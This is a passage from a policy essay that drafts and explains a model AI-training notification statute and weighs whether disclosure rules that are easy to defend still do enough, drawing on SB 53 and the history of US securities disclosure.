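> (1) A large developer whose training run passes 10^26 FLOP shall notify the Office within 30 days of doing so. The notice shall give the developer's name, the date, and an estimate of the run's final size. (2) This Act does not limit the computation a developer may use. A developer does not need the Office's approval or reply to start, continue or finish training, or to release a model. (3) "Large developer" means a company that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. "Training run" includes any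 later training of the same model by the same developer. (4) The Attorney General may seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that knowingly fails to notify the Office or knowingly gives it false information. A developer that makes any other mistake has 14 days after a warning to correct it, and faces the same penalty if it does not. This Act creates no criminal offence. (5) This Act applies to runs that pass 10^26 FLOP on or after July 1, 2027. Each January, the Office shall publish the number of notices it received and the range of sizes reported.

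Subsection 1 rewrites a prohibition and its exception as a requirement to send a notice, so no part of the sentence forbids training. The deadline also falls after the run passes the figure. A company whose run passed it on March 29 would have until April 28 to send its notice, and could train throughout. The list of what the notice must contain stops the Office from demanding trade secrets as part of the "manner" of reporting.

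Supporters can quote subsection 2 to answer the claims about a cap and a licence. It begins with "This Act" because other laws might still require a licence, which would make a broader promise false. Subsection 3 excludes start-ups from the rule. Its second sentence stops a company from splitting one large run into two smaller ones and reporting neither.

The word "knowingly" in subsection 4 protects the engineer with the bad estimate. The 14-day period covers only honest mistakes, because a company that hid a run on purpose shouldn't be able to escape by filing after the state found out. The subsection's last sentence stops short of promising that nobody could ever be prosecuted, because a general fraud law might still apply. Subsection 5 gives companies time to prepare and gives the public something to read each year.

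The second draft is longer and would give the Office less useful information. The Office would no longer hear about a run in advance, and would hear nothing from the well-funded laboratory with $40 million in revenue. If the legislature needs early warning, it could ask for notice of planned runs and keep subsection 2 unchanged, because telling an office about a plan is different from waiting for its consent.

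Better drafting would not have prevented every misdescription. Biden's order contained nothing like "No person shall conduct a training run", and Horowitz still described its threshold as a limit. The redraft mainly helps people who are willing to check, including reporters, legislators' staff and the lawyers who advise companies.

### Whether the rule is still worth keeping

The main objection to this advice is that a rule made hard to attack may do too little to be worth keeping. Disclosure rules are especially prone to this. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined 18 American and international disclosure policies and found that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive, often because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who need it.

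Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes SB 53 as narrower than earlier proposals, and the law gives the objection some support. A late amendment limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, which made the law easier to defend against complaints about paperwork. But a developer that loses control of a model and regains it before anyone gets hurt may now have nothing to report. California will therefore hear about fewer near misses, which aviation regulators have found very informative.

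Scheffler's work suggests that legislators can't always avoid "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which the concessions that get a law passed leave it weaker afterwards. He doubts that lawmakers could escape these tradeoffs just by thinking harder about durability. Mandatory AI audits, for example, would create a profession with a financial interest in defending the law, which is the kind of support Patashnik recommends. But they would also cost developers money and give them more reason to oppose the bill.

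The objection is much weaker against choices that only make a rule clearer. Defining "shutdown", putting the duty before the exceptions and publishing an accurate summary need not remove any protection. A legislature could do all three for a strict licensing rule as easily as for a notice requirement. But revenue floors, harm requirements and duties copied from current practice each leave out companies or events that the rule might otherwise have covered. Before making such a concession, legislators should ask for evidence that it will win votes or prevent a repeal.

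A weak rule can also be strengthened over time. When Congress created the US financial disclosure system in 1933 and 1934, it left out railroad stocks and all shares already issued, and gave companies broad discretion over how to present their accounts. Felix Frankfurter, who advised President Roosevelt on the legislation, called the first of the two laws a "modest first installment of legislative controls". The system improved slowly. Fung and colleagues report that companies did not have to disclose their accounting policies until 1963, and that the country had no authoritative body for accounting standards for about 40 years. Most of the improvements followed a scandal or a market crash, when investors and officials were angry enough to overcome opposition from business.

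Forty years is a long time to wait for a usable AI disclosure system. The comparison also creates a difficulty for supporters who defend a mild AI law as a first step, because opponents can fairly cite them as evidence that stricter rules will follow. Supporters can still truthfully say that the present law requires no licence, but they can't promise that it will stay that way.
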